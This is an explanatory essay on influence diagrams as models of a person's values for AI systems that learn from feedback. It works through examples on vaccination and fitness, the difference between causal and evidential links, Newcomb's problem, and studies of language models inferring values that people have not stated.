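# Influence diagrams as models of human values for AI systems that learn from feedback

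## What is an influence diagram of a person's values?

An influence diagram, which some authors call a decision network, is a graph of a decision. Its nodes stand for what a person can do, what is uncertain and what the person cares about, and its arrows show how these depend on one another. The arrows never form a cycle. Once the numbers for the nodes are filled in, the diagram determines which option is best by the person's own standards.

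Decision analysts, who help people and organisations make hard choices, invented influence diagrams as a tool for giving advice. An AI system could also use one as a model of what someone wants. The main advantage is that the diagram can represent the reasons a person wants something. For example, most people who want a flu vaccine want it to avoid the flu, and an influence diagram shows the vaccine and the flu as separate nodes with an arrow between them.

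### Where the method came from

Before influence diagrams, analysts drew decision trees. A decision tree has a branch for every option and every way an uncertain event can turn out, so each further event multiplies the branches, and ten yes-or-no events make 1,024 paths. *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard, Matheson and colleagues, 2006) dates the first use of influence diagrams to 1973, in a model of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf that had too many scenarios for a conventional tree. The analysts wanted to measure the value of the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected. At first they saw the diagrams as a way to get smaller trees that needed fewer probability judgements. Then they found that the diagrams also helped analysts, experts and policy makers understand one another.

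Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, places the invention slightly later, in the late 1970s, but written evidence supports the earlier date. Miller (1974), in *Software Development for Decision Analysis*, a progress report to the Pentagon's research agency, lists an internal memorandum of October 1974 titled "Coalescence and Influence Diagrams". (Coalescence means cutting the redundant parts out of a decision tree.) Ronald Howard and James Matheson set out the method in a 1981 technical report, which a journal published only in 2005 as *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005). Its abstract presents the diagram as a formal description that computers can process and people without technical training can read. If an AI system is to hold a diagram of a person's values, this readability matters because that person could then look at the diagram and object.

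### Nodes, arrows and tables

A decision node, drawn as a rectangle, is a variable that the person sets. A chance node, drawn as an oval, is an uncertain variable such as tomorrow's weather or the result of a medical test. A utility node, usually drawn as a diamond, holds a number for how good or bad things are for the person. Much of the literature calls it a value node. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it.

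*Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2010) explains that the meaning of an arrow depends on the kind of node it enters. An arrow into a chance node means that the node's probabilities may depend on the parent's value. This leaves open whether the parent must also be a cause. An arrow into a utility node means that the utility is a function of the parent. An arrow into a decision node means that the person will know the parent's value when making the choice.

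An arrow into a decision shows what the person will know when she decides. People often misread these arrows as a list of what the decision "depends upon", which Shachter warns against in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, since every part of the diagram bears on a good decision. In one of his examples, a woman chooses a holiday activity after seeing a long-range weather forecast. The forecast has an arrow into her decision, but the weather does not, because she will not know it yet. The weather is still what she really cares about, so it has an arrow into her satisfaction, as does the activity she picks. If the analyst deletes the arrow from the forecast to her decision, she has to choose without seeing it, and the best result she can expect falls or stays the same. The size of the drop is the forecast's value to her. The analysts of 1973 wanted to measure the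 same kind of quantity for intelligence reports.

Each chance node has a probability table, which gives a probability distribution for every combination of its parents' values. Each utility node has a utility table, which gives a number for every combination of its parents' values. A decision node starts without a table. Solving the diagram produces one, called a policy, which gives the best option for each thing the person might know when choosing.

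"Best" here means highest expected utility. Write $d$ for the person's choices and $c$ for one complete way in which all the chance nodes could turn out. The probability of $c$ is the product of the relevant entries in the probability tables:

$$P(c \mid d) = \prod_j P(c_j \mid \text{parents of } C_j)$$

With $k$ utility nodes, the total utility of an outcome is the sum of their entries, and the expected utility of $d$ weights each total by its probability:

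$$EU(d) = \sum_c P(c \mid d)\,\bigl[\,U_1 + U_2 + \dots + U_k\,\bigr]$$

Each $U_i$ is the entry in the $i$-th utility table for the values that its parents take in that outcome. When a decision comes after some observation, a policy replaces the fixed choice $d$, and the sum is computed in the same way. *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2012) gives this definition in slightly different notation.

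Adding the utilities up assumes that the badness of one thing does not change with the presence of another, unless both are parents of the same utility node. Mauá and his co-authors prove that for any diagram with several utility nodes, there is another with a single one that gives each strategy the same expected utility as the original, so the best strategy is also the same. Separate nodes make the diagram easier to read because they show separately the different things a person cares about.

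### A worked example

Miriam is deciding whether to have a flu vaccine this winter. Her diagram has four nodes. *Vaccine* is a decision node with the options yes and no. *Flu* is a chance node whose only parent is *Vaccine*. Her chance of catching flu is 0.1 with the vaccine and 0.3 without it. *Health* is a utility node whose only parent is *Flu*. Its value is −100 if she catches flu and 0 if she does not. *Injection* is a second utility node, whose only parent is *Vaccine*. Its value is −5 if she has the vaccine, for the sore arm and the trip to the clinic, and 0 if she does not.

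The choice and the chance event can combine in four ways:

| Vaccine | Flu | Probability, given the choice | Health | Injection | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 | −100 | −5 | −105 |
| Yes | No | 0.9 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| No | No | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the vaccine, Miriam's expected utility is 0.1 × (−105) + 0.9 × (−5) = −15. Without it, her expected utility is 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 0 = −30, so she should have the vaccine.

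Because the utilities add, the advantage splits into two parts. The vaccine lowers her chance of flu by 0.2, and flu is 100 points worse than no flu, so the vaccine's benefit is 0.2 × 100 = 20. The injection lowers her utility by 5, which leaves a net value of 15. The unit is arbitrary, so doubling every utility would not change what she should do. The ratios are meaningful, however, and here they show that Miriam values the protection as much as being spared four injections.

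### Means and ends

The number 20 is calculated from a fact about vaccines and a fact about how much Miriam minds flu, and appears in none of her tables. A thing has terminal value if a person values it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it helps to bring about something else the person values. In Miriam's diagram, staying free of flu is a terminal value, and the vaccine has an instrumental value of 20. The vaccination also has a small terminal *dis*value, the −5 for the injection, so one act can have both kinds of value.

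A change in the facts can change one kind of value without changing the other. Suppose this year's vaccine turns out to be a poor match for the virus, and Miriam's chance of flu is 0.3 whether or not she gets it. Her expected utility is now −35 with the vaccine and −30 without, so she should stay at home. The utility tables are the same, and she minds flu exactly as much as before, but the vaccine's instrumental value has fallen to zero.

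The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates this point with someone whose sister has pneumonia. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. Her sibling wants to give her the penicillin, but would fight just as hard to keep it away from her after coming to believe that it was poison. The essay begins with a simple model in which actions lead directly to outcomes, and only outcomes have utilities. Instrumental values disappear from that model because it has no events between an action and its outcome. They return once the model represents how events lead to other events, which an influence diagram does with chance nodes between a decision and a utility node.

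An act can also be a means less directly, by informing a later decision. Shachter draws a diagram for a patient with suspected herpes encephalitis, a brain infection that is usually fatal without treatment. A biopsy would show whether she has it. The biopsy doesn't treat the infection and can cause severe complications, so it is valuable only because it would inform the doctors' decision about whether to give her a drug that also has serious side effects.

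In decision analysis, Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* separates fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they serve the fundamental ones. For an oil pipeline, following the authorised safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which is a means to fewer accidents and so to less loss of life. Keeney insists that an evaluation should score only the fundamental objectives, because scoring the means as well would be "double counting".

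Double counting can lead to bad advice, as Miriam's case shows. Suppose an analyst hears that she values the vaccine at 20 and includes a third utility node that adds 20 points for being vaccinated. The vaccine's net value rises from 15 to 35, which doesn't change the advice while the vaccine works. If the vaccine stopped working, the expected utility of having it would be −30 − 5 + 20 = −15, against −30 for staying at home, so the advice would still be to get vaccinated even though the injection would do nothing.

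What counts as an end depends partly on where the modeller stops adding detail. Keeney tells decision makers to ask of each value on their list, "Why do I care about this value". Miriam might answer that flu is bad because she feels wretched and loses a week's pay. A more detailed diagram would then make *Flu* a chance node leading to both. The shorter diagram treats flu as an end, which does no harm as long as flu keeps making her feel wretched and lose pay at the usual rate.

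### What a single score leaves out

A simpler model of Miriam would store one score per outcome, such as −15 for "Miriam vaccinated" and −30 for "Miriam not vaccinated". These scores predict that she will choose the vaccine, but they don't include her reasons for wanting it.

Many different people would fit these two scores. Suppose Miriam's neighbour does not mind flu, but her best friend is the nurse at the clinic, so the visit is worth 15 points to her even after the sore arm. The gap between her two options is also 15, so the two women behave alike as long as nothing changes. If the vaccine stops working, Miriam stays at home but the neighbour still goes. If a pharmacy starts to sell a nasal spray that protects as well as the injection and causes no discomfort, Miriam should switch to it, since her expected utility would be −10 instead of −15, but the neighbour has no reason to. A system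 that has only the two scores has no score for the spray and no basis for predicting how either woman would respond to these changes.

A more careful scoring scheme would do much better by rating all four rows of the table above. The totals show that flu lowers Miriam's score by 100 points whether or not she has had the injection. But this works only because the rows mention flu. To make a choice from those scores, a system also needs the probabilities, and once it has them it has most of an influence diagram.

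### Running the diagram in reverse

In most work with influence diagrams, the values are known and the aim is to find the strategy with the highest expected utility. Mauá and his co-authors call this the diagram's primary use. *Heckerthoughts* (2023), an introduction to graphical models, divides decision making into selecting alternatives, specifying what is uncertain and specifying preferences over outcomes. In the primary use, the decision maker and the analyst do all three between them, and the computer does the calculations. Bielza and her co-authors mention a large example, IctNeo, which models the management of jaundice in newborns for a public hospital in Madrid.

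Getting the numbers from people is slow. According to the same review, the best-known interview protocol for probabilities can take up to thirty minutes per number, networks typically have thousands of numbers, and utilities are at least as hard to get. People also leave out some of their values, so an adviser who waits for a complete statement may never get one. Keeney reports that research has found people typically list only about half of the values that bear on a decision important to them, and that the ones they miss matter about as much as the ones they name.

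The alternative is to watch what the person does and infer their values from it. *Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits* (Bhattacharjya and Shachter, 2012) gives the example of a friend deciding whether to bring an umbrella. In her own diagram, the umbrella is a decision node, and a utility node represents how she feels about being wet or encumbered. In the diagram of someone waiting for her, the umbrella is a chance node, an uncertain event correlated with the weather.

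Milch and Koller (2013), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, connect the two views. They model the other agent's decision as an influence diagram, assume that the agent acts rationally, and use decision theory to calculate the probability of each action given what the agent has observed. These probabilities turn the decision node into a chance node, so an observer can treat the agent's actual choice as evidence about everything else in the diagram. In their running example, an imagined crisis, Iraq may have tested whether a vaccine protects American troops against anthrax, and the United States has not. If Iraq then buys anthrax, the purchase is evidence that the vaccine does not work, because Iraq would have had less reason to buy if it knew that the vaccine worked. Milch and Koller mostly infer facts and beliefs, but they note that the method extends to an agent's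 preferences.

Miriam's diagram shows what the extension involves. Suppose an AI system knows both chances of flu and the cost of the injection, but not $L$, the amount she minds flu. If she chooses what is best for her, she has the vaccine only if 0.2 × $L$ is at least 5, so $L$ must be at least 25. Suppose the system began with three equally likely guesses for $L$: 10, 50 and 100. When Miriam has the injection, the system rules out 10 and gives the other two guesses a probability of one half each. The next winter her clinic has closed, and the journey to another one raises the cost from 5 to 15. She still goes, which requires $L$ to be at least 75, so only the guess of 100 remains.

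Feedback is any human signal an AI system learns from, including choices, comparisons between options, ratings, corrections and stated reasons. Value inference means working out from feedback what a person values, and why. Different signals help with different parts of the diagram. Miriam's two trips to the clinic narrowed down a number in a utility table, but only because the system already had a node for flu and represented flu as what she wanted to avoid. If she says that she cannot face another January in bed, that identifies which node the number belongs to without supplying the number.

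## Does an arrow mean that one thing causes another?

That depends on the kind of diagram. In Miriam's diagram, the arrow from *Vaccine* to *Flu* is causal because the vaccine prevents flu. But an arrow between two chance nodes may mean only that one variable carries information about the other, which is how decision analysts originally read such arrows. Later researchers wanted to predict the effects of actions on any variable, so they defined stricter diagrams in which the arrows stand for causes. A diagram that is correct under the original reading may not meet this stricter definition.

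### Arrows as relevance

To draw an ordinary influence diagram, an analyst puts the chance variables in some order, $x_1$ to $x_n$. She takes each variable in turn and asks the decision maker which of the decisions and earlier variables he would need to know before the rest stopped telling him anything more about it. Those become its parents:

$$P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},D) = P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

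Here $D$ stands for the decisions. Heckerman and Shachter describe this procedure in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* and call the resulting arrows relevance arcs. Howard came to prefer the word "relevance" to "influence". The procedure does not refer to causes, and the analyst makes firm claims by leaving arrows out. In one of Shachter's examples, no arrow runs from yesterday's share price to tomorrow's, which means that an investor who knows today's price learns nothing more about tomorrow's from yesterday's.

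A second running example shows what relevance arrows can and cannot do. Daniel wants to feel well. He may or may not be physically fit, and he thinks the two are equally likely. Fit people usually have a low resting heart rate, and they feel well more often. His diagram has three chance nodes:

- *Fitness* ($F$) has probability 0.5.
- *Low resting heart rate* ($L$) has probability 0.9 if he is fit and 0.2 if he is not.
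- *Feeling well* ($W$) has probability 0.8 if he is fit and 0.3 if he is not.

Arrows run from $F$ to $L$ and from $F$ to $W$. Fitness is a common cause of the other two variables, meaning that it influences both, which makes them correlated. Feeling well has a utility of 100 for Daniel, and nothing else in the diagram has any utility.

Before he measures anything, Daniel's chance of feeling well is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. His chance of a low heart rate happens to be 0.55 as well. Suppose he takes his pulse and finds that it is low. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he is fit rises to 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.818, so

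$$P(W \mid L) = 0.818 \times 0.8 + 0.182 \times 0.3 = 0.709$$

If his heart rate is not low, the probability that he is fit falls to 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.111, and his chance of feeling well falls to 0.356.

This calculation went against the direction of the arrow from $F$ to $L$. An analyst can also turn the arrow around, which is called arrow reversal. In Shachter's version, the two nodes first inherit each other's parents. The analyst then multiplies their tables to get a joint distribution and factors it in the opposite order. She can't do this if another path of arrows leads from the first node to the second, because the reversal would then create a cycle.

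In Daniel's diagram neither node has any other parents, so only the tables change. $L$ now comes first, with probability 0.55. $F$ has probability 0.818 if $L$ is true and 0.111 if it is false, and the table for $W$ stays the same. The graph is now $L \rightarrow F \rightarrow W$, and it gives every combination of the three variables the same probability as before. For example, the probability that all three are true was 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36, and it is now 0.55 × 0.818 × 0.8 = 0.36.

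Reversing an arrow can also add arrows that are clearly not causal. Shachter starts from a diagram in which risky behaviour affects whether a woman has HIV, while her infection and the type of test she takes both affect her test result. Reversing the arrow between infection and result adds an arrow from the type of test to the infection, because what she can infer about her infection from a result depends on which test produced it.

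### Setting a variable from outside

Suppose Daniel hears of a drug that slows the heart and does nothing else. If he takes it, his low heart rate will no longer be a sign of fitness, since he would have it either way. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $do(L)$ for this kind of change, an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it as replacing whatever normally determines the variable with a constant. In terms of probability tables, an intervention that sets $X$ to the value $x$ removes the table for $X$ and keeps all the others:

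$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n \mid do(X = x)) = \prod_{V_i \neq X} P(v_i \mid \text{parents of } V_i)$$

The formula applies to combinations in which $X$ has the value $x$, and all others get probability zero. In Daniel's original diagram, $do(L)$ removes the arrow from $F$ to $L$, so his chance of being fit stays at 0.5. His chance of feeling well is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.55 for $do(\text{not-}L)$.

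In the redrawn graph, $L \rightarrow F \rightarrow W$, no arrow enters $L$, so setting $L$ removes no arrows. Setting $L$ therefore has the same effect as learning it, and $do(L)$ gives 0.709. The graph is as good a relevance diagram as the original. But if its arrows are read as causes, it implies that the drug makes people fit and is worth about 16 points to Daniel, when it is worth nothing to him.

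Reversing the other arrow of the original diagram gives one more graph with the same joint distribution, $W \rightarrow F \rightarrow L$. Read causally, it implies that feeling well makes people fit, and that getting fit would do nothing for how Daniel feels. The three graphs agree about what he can learn from his pulse and disagree about what he can change:

| Graph, read causally | Chance of $W$ after learning $L$ | Chance of $W$ after $do(L)$ | Chance of $W$ after $do(F)$ |
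|---|---|---|---|
| $L \leftarrow F \rightarrow W$ | 0.709 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| $L \rightarrow F \rightarrow W$ | 0.709 | 0.709 | 0.8 |
| $W \rightarrow F \rightarrow L$ | 0.709 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A link from A to B is causal if setting A from outside changes the probability of B. It is evidential if learning A changes the probability of B but setting A does not. If Daniel left fitness out of his diagram, he would need an arrow directly from $L$ to $W$, with 0.709 and 0.356 in the table. That arrow would be evidential, and an AI system that treated it as causal would try to slow his heart.

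People seem to draw this distinction without being taught it. The book chapter *Decision Making via Graphical Models* points out that someone with grey hair is more likely to be over fifty, but that dyeing hair grey does not make a person older. It cites experiments in which people who believed that one thing caused another expected that changing the effect would not change the cause.

Unlike the drug in Daniel's example, many real drugs that slow the heart can also make people tired, and such a drug would need its own arrow to $W$. Heckerman and Shachter raise a general form of this problem against Pearl's approach. They imagine testing whether wealth makes a man happy by giving him a large sum and telling him that it is stolen. If the theft bothers him, the gift affects his happiness directly as well as through his wealth, so it does not count as simply setting his wealth. One must already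 know something about causes to know which actions count as interventions on a variable.

### What a decision can change

Even an ordinary influence diagram has some causal content. A person uses it to compare the expected utilities of her options, so its tables have to give the probabilities that would result from each choice. This is why Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, says that influence diagrams specify a causal relationship between a decision and its descendants, the nodes that one can reach from it by following arrows. Arrows between other chance nodes don't have to be causal, as long as the diagram gives the right joint distribution.

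Suppose Daniel can join a running club, which would raise his chance of being fit from 0.5 to 0.7 and his chance of feeling well from 0.55 to 0.65. The diagram has a decision node for the club, with an arrow to $F$. If an analyst reverses the arrow between $F$ and $L$, $L$ inherits an arrow from the club. The new diagram still gives a 0.65 chance of feeling well if he joins and 0.55 if he stays at home. It therefore leads to the right decision about the club, even though its arrow from heart rate to fitness points the wrong way.

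Decision analysts long avoided the word "cause". According to *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013), a 1994 conference paper that later went online, the main reason was that nobody had given them a precise definition. The paper offers one that depends on which decisions are available. A set of variables makes up the causes of an outcome, with respect to a decision, if three conditions hold: the decision can change the outcome, any two options that give those variables the same values also give the same outcome, and the set is as small as possible.

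Their 1995 sequel, *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013), applies the definition to a doctor deciding whether to recommend a treatment, which the patient may or may not take. If the recommendation can affect recovery only by getting the patient to take the treatment, then taking it is a cause of recovery with respect to the doctor's decision.

An ordinary diagram of this case may still need an arrow straight from the recommendation to recovery. Suppose the diagram leaves out a gene that affects how patients respond to advice and to treatment. Among patients who took the treatment, those who took it against advice may then differ genetically from those who followed advice, so the recommendation helps predict recovery. The diagram still gives the right overall effect of recommending the treatment, but the arrow from the recommendation to recovery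 does not stand for a direct cause.

An arrow can also be missing where one thing does cause another. If someone bets on a fair coin, the chance of winning is one half whichever side she picks, so a relevance diagram needs no arrow from *Bet* to *Win*. On any particular toss, though, changing the bet would change whether she wins.

Under this definition, a variable that no available decision can alter is not a cause of anything. The doctor need not settle whether the patient's gene causes recovery or is merely correlated with it, unless gene therapy becomes available to change the gene. Heckerman and Shachter count this as an advantage, because a decision maker can ignore causal questions that make no difference to the choice.

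That simplification works for an adviser with a fixed list of options. An AI system that helps Daniel may find options he has never considered, such as the heart-slowing drug, and each new option may set a variable that nobody could set before. The system therefore needs to identify which arrows are causal before it can determine which ones it will use.

The term "causal influence diagram" has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, used by Heckerman and Shachter, a variable must take the same value under any two decision options that give its parents the same values. This doesn't constrain arrows between variables that the decisions cannot affect. Everitt and colleagues note that influence diagrams do not generally have causal meaning, but they use the stronger sense for their own diagrams and assume that the arrows reflect the causal structure of the environment. Arrows into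 decisions keep their usual meaning, and Everitt, Carey and colleagues call them information links in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*.

### Learning the arrows from data

The assumptions an AI system needs to learn a diagram from data depend on the kind of diagram. Heckerman (2013) works out those assumptions for each kind in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks*, originally a 1995 conference paper.

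For an ordinary influence diagram, the program learns only the relevance arrows and their probabilities. The decision maker already knows what he will observe before he chooses and what his utility depends on, so the program takes those arrows as given. It treats past decisions as chance variables, except that no relevance arrow may point to them. An AI system learning someone else's diagram does not start with the decision maker's knowledge, since the arrows into the utility nodes are a large part of what it has to learn.

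Heckerman's two kinds of learning differ most over graphs like Daniel's three. Ordinary learning treats them as a single hypothesis, because there a graph only specifies which probability distributions are possible, and these graphs all allow the same ones. In causal learning, at most one of them can be true, unless the variables determine each other exactly, as the pressure and volume of a closed system do. Heckerman therefore assumes only that observational data cannot help someone who knows little about the subject choose between such graphs. He thinks this assumption is less reasonable for someone who knows the field well. For example, a doctor who is unsure which of two diseases causes the other may still have definite ideas about how each would do so.

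Causal learning also needs assumptions about mechanisms. A mechanism here is how a variable would respond to every setting of its causes. Nobody can observe the whole mechanism that links one person's smoking to lung cancer, because a smoker who quits never finds out what would have happened if they had continued. Heckerman's program treats the person's responses to quitting and to continuing as independent. He admits that they are not, since someone who gets cancer after quitting would probably also have got it by continuing. The program will therefore give wrong answers about what would have happened to a particular person, but it can still learn the correct probability of cancer for each choice.

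The program must also assume that the mechanisms of different variables are independent. Heckerman's counterexample is a circuit whose components can fail together when it overheats. Adding temperature to the diagram solves that problem, but in other cases the missing variable may be unobservable.

Experiments can distinguish between the rival graphs. When an experimenter sets a variable, the program cuts the arrows into it, as $do$ requires, and updates the other tables. If researchers gave the heart-slowing drug to randomly chosen people, and those people felt well no more often than anyone else, that would be evidence against $L \rightarrow F \rightarrow W$. If a training programme made randomly chosen people fit and they felt well more often, that would be evidence against $W \rightarrow F \rightarrow L$. Once the causal structure is known, observation is sometimes enough to measure an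 effect. If fitness is the common cause, Daniel can read his 0.8 chance of feeling well after $do(F)$ from his original table.

### Good news and good effects

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a rational person should choose by what her acts indicate or by what they bring about. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey measured the value of a proposition by its desirability, which is the expected utility of the world given that the proposition is true. Desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. Causal expected utility measures what an act would bring about. For a low heart rate, the two quantities are:

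$$E[U \mid L] = 100 \times 0.709 = 70.9 \qquad E[U \mid do(L)] = 100 \times 0.55 = 55$$

Daniel should be pleased to learn that his heart rate is low, because the news that it is not low has a desirability of only 35.6. But he has no reason to make it low, since $do(\text{not-}L)$ also gives 55. What a system learns from his feedback therefore depends on the question. Asking how glad he would be to find that his heart rate was low measures desirability, whereas offering him the drug tests what he thinks the drug would do for him.

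*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the same contrast to define two theories of choice. Evidential decision theory conditions on the act and recommends the one with the highest news value, while causal decision theory applies $do$ to the act and recommends the one with the best effects.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. One box visibly contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. The expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 conditional on taking only the closed box, and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 conditional on taking both. Under evidential decision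 theory, the player should therefore take only the closed box. But the choice cannot change what is already in that box, so taking both always adds $1,000, and under causal decision theory the player should take both.

Defenders of the evidential theory reply that its followers almost always leave with a million and causal decision theorists almost never do. MacDermott and colleagues first draw the problem with an arrow from the player's decision to the prediction, which they say is not causal. To make every arrow causal, they add the player's predisposition as a common cause of both. The graph then has the same fork as Daniel's, with predisposition in place of fitness. Causal decision theory can also be stated without graphs, and *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) points out that any other version that treats the prediction as causally independent of the act will also recommend taking both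 boxes.

The rule that a decision's descendants must be its effects therefore belongs to the causal side of this debate. If fit and unfit people are equally likely to take the drug, Daniel's taking it is no evidence about his fitness, so his chance of feeling well is 0.55 on either theory. The theories can give different answers only when a choice is evidence about something it does not cause, as in Newcomb's problem.

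### Parts and wholes

Some links from A to B are constitutive, which means that A is part of what B consists in, rather than a cause or sign of B. Suppose that, for Daniel, feeling well consists in being free of pain and having energy. Being free of pain is then part of feeling well, whereas fitness is a cause of it. Shachter draws one of Keeney's hierarchies of objectives, for automobile safety, as an influence diagram. Arrows in such a hierarchy often make most sense as constitutive links, since fewer deaths on the road are part of what greater safety means.

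Constitutive links are easy to confuse with causal ones because they respond to intervention in the same way. If a doctor relieves Daniel's pain, the chance that he feels well goes up. A definition of cause based on decisions may not separate constitutive links from causal ones. Heckerman and Shachter extend their coin example with a variable for whether the bet matches the coin. Under the rules of the game, winning consists in matching the coin, and by their definition each is a cause of the other with respect to the bet. If the person tossing the coin might cheat, so that a matching bet could still lose, matching is a cause of winning, but winning is not a cause of matching.

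Unlike an effect, a whole cannot be set while its parts stay the same. An experimenter could in principle slow Daniel's heart without changing his fitness, but if feeling well consists in the absence of pain and exhaustion, nobody could make him feel well while he was still in pain and exhausted. A diagram with constitutive links must therefore restrict which variables $do$ can set separately.

The other difference is how the value of the part can change. When the flu vaccine was a poor match for the virus, its instrumental value to Miriam fell to zero. Daniel could not discover that being free of pain contributes nothing to feeling well without first changing his idea of what feeling well is. So being free of pain is not just a means for him, but shares in the terminal value of feeling well. Giving it points on top of the 100 for *Feeling well* would still be double counting, unless he also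 minds pain for some other reason.

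## How could an AI infer values that a person has never expressed?

An AI could infer them from the values a person has expressed and her beliefs about what leads to what. If a system knows that Miriam dreads flu and thinks crowded rooms spread it, it can infer that she would rather not work in one, even if nobody has asked her. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that an AI system could learn far more about people's values from such inferences than from their behaviour alone. The idea is good, but the paper's formula needs a correction.

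### Values that never show

De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never had a chance to show this by running away from one. People have countless such values, because De Font-Reaulx counts as a value any judgement that a person would make if she encountered an outcome, even if she has never thought about it. A function $V$ represents her values by giving a number to every outcome $o$ that she cares about. Her behaviour reveals $V$ for only some outcomes, so a system that gets all of those right could still be wrong about the rest. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalisation problem.

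Interpreting a choice correctly is a separate problem, which arises, for example, when a shopper picks up a tin of anchovies thinking it is tuna. Even a system that interpreted every choice perfectly would have to guess how people value outcomes that no choice had involved, and it would have to guess about more of these outcomes as it became more powerful. A program that picks the next song only has to predict its listener's taste in music, but a system that can introduce new technologies has to predict how people would value results that have never occurred.

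### Predicting from other people

An AI can infer some unexpressed values from correlations. Spotify predicts whether a listener will enjoy a band she has never heard by combining her history with data on other listeners. De Font-Reaulx accepts that this works for music but argues that it will not work everywhere. Many outcomes matter to a person because of the details of her own life, so there are few similar cases in the population, and for unprecedented outcomes there are none.

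Experiments with "digital twins" give the first reason some support. A digital twin is a language model given detailed information about a real person and prompted to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to the people and their twins in 19 studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only 0.20. The twins scored 0.748 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 for models given only 14 demographic facts about each person and 0.734 for models given no information about the person.

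Accuracy can therefore look high when a model has learned almost nothing about the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality questionnaires, where many models' predictions for individuals stayed close to their predictions for people in general. An earlier study based on two-hour interviews found much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that it compared each person's answers across different questions, and that a model can do well on that measure by predicting common answers.

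These results are weaker evidence for de Font-Reaulx's alternative. Nothing stopped the language models from reasoning about each person's means and ends, so their failure does not show that such reasoning would have worked.

### From one value to another

De Font-Reaulx argues that people predict one another's values from much less data. He does not know the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. The cousin presumably values health and bodily integrity, and a scorpion threatens both. The same reasoning applies to a new kind of catastrophe. Nobody has expressed an attitude to it, but it would destroy things we know people care about.

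Nearly everyone minds scorpions, so a system that knew only the population average would also make the right prediction about the cousin. The scorpion example therefore does not establish that the prediction comes from reasoning about means and ends. A better test is an unusual person, such as a zoologist who might be delighted to find her rarest scorpion in her bedroom after it escaped. A system that knew her goal could predict this, but one that knew only the population average would not.

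The proposal extends Bayesian theory of mind, a family of models that assume people act sensibly on their beliefs and desires, and that use Bayes' rule to infer both from people's actions. De Font-Reaulx adds that the assumption linking actions to values also links values to each other. In the paper's example, if a system knows that Miriam values being free of flu and believes that the vaccine helps, it can infer that she values being vaccinated and will probably have the injection. If it instead sees her having the injection, it can infer that she values being vaccinated, and then that she values being free of flu.

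Reasoning forwards from known values and beliefs is a calculation, whereas reasoning backwards to them is a guess at the best explanation. Miriam's neighbour also had the injection, but she went because she wanted to see her friend, the nurse. A system that reasons backwards needs some prior idea of why people usually have vaccines.

The two directions are most useful together. The system has already inferred from Miriam's trips to the clinic for flu vaccines that flu is worth −100 to her. Now her employer plans to move her to a crowded office, which she thinks would raise her chance of flu from 0.1 to 0.15. The system can infer that this increase is worth −100 × 0.05 = −5 to her, so she should mind the move about as much as an injection, unless she cares about the office for other reasons.

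Language models do not yet reliably infer values that a person has never expressed. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be in family medicine. An assistant that understood the patient's reason would recommend doctors in any specialty who explain well, while one that noticed only the coincidence would recommend family doctors. In the benchmark, each model read up to 40 choices in which a value, such as avoiding harm, always came with a surface feature, such as formal language. It then had to predict a choice in which one option had the value and the other had the surface feature. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 predicted the option with the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Instructing them to follow the value raised this to 33%.

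The models matched options to values much better when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which values were involved, so the hard part seems to be working out the value from the choices. The test is severe because the value and the surface feature both fitted the earlier choices perfectly, so a prediction based on the surface feature may be reasonable.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, came closer to testing inference from value to value. They invented 100 users with preferences that share an underlying reason. For instance, someone who prefers cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may also want eco-friendly cleaning supplies. The models read conversations that revealed one preference, then answered a question that depended on the other. They did worse on these questions than on questions about the preferences in the conversations. For five of the seven models,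 a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences closed the gap. Those models could make many of the inferences but didn't make them without the reminder.

A system that reasons over an explicit graph also needs a way to obtain that graph. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a program that proposes a Bayesian model of someone's mind for a particular question, uses it to infer the unknown belief or goal, and adjusts the model based on the result. People therefore don't have to design a new model for every situation.

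### Preferences without reasons

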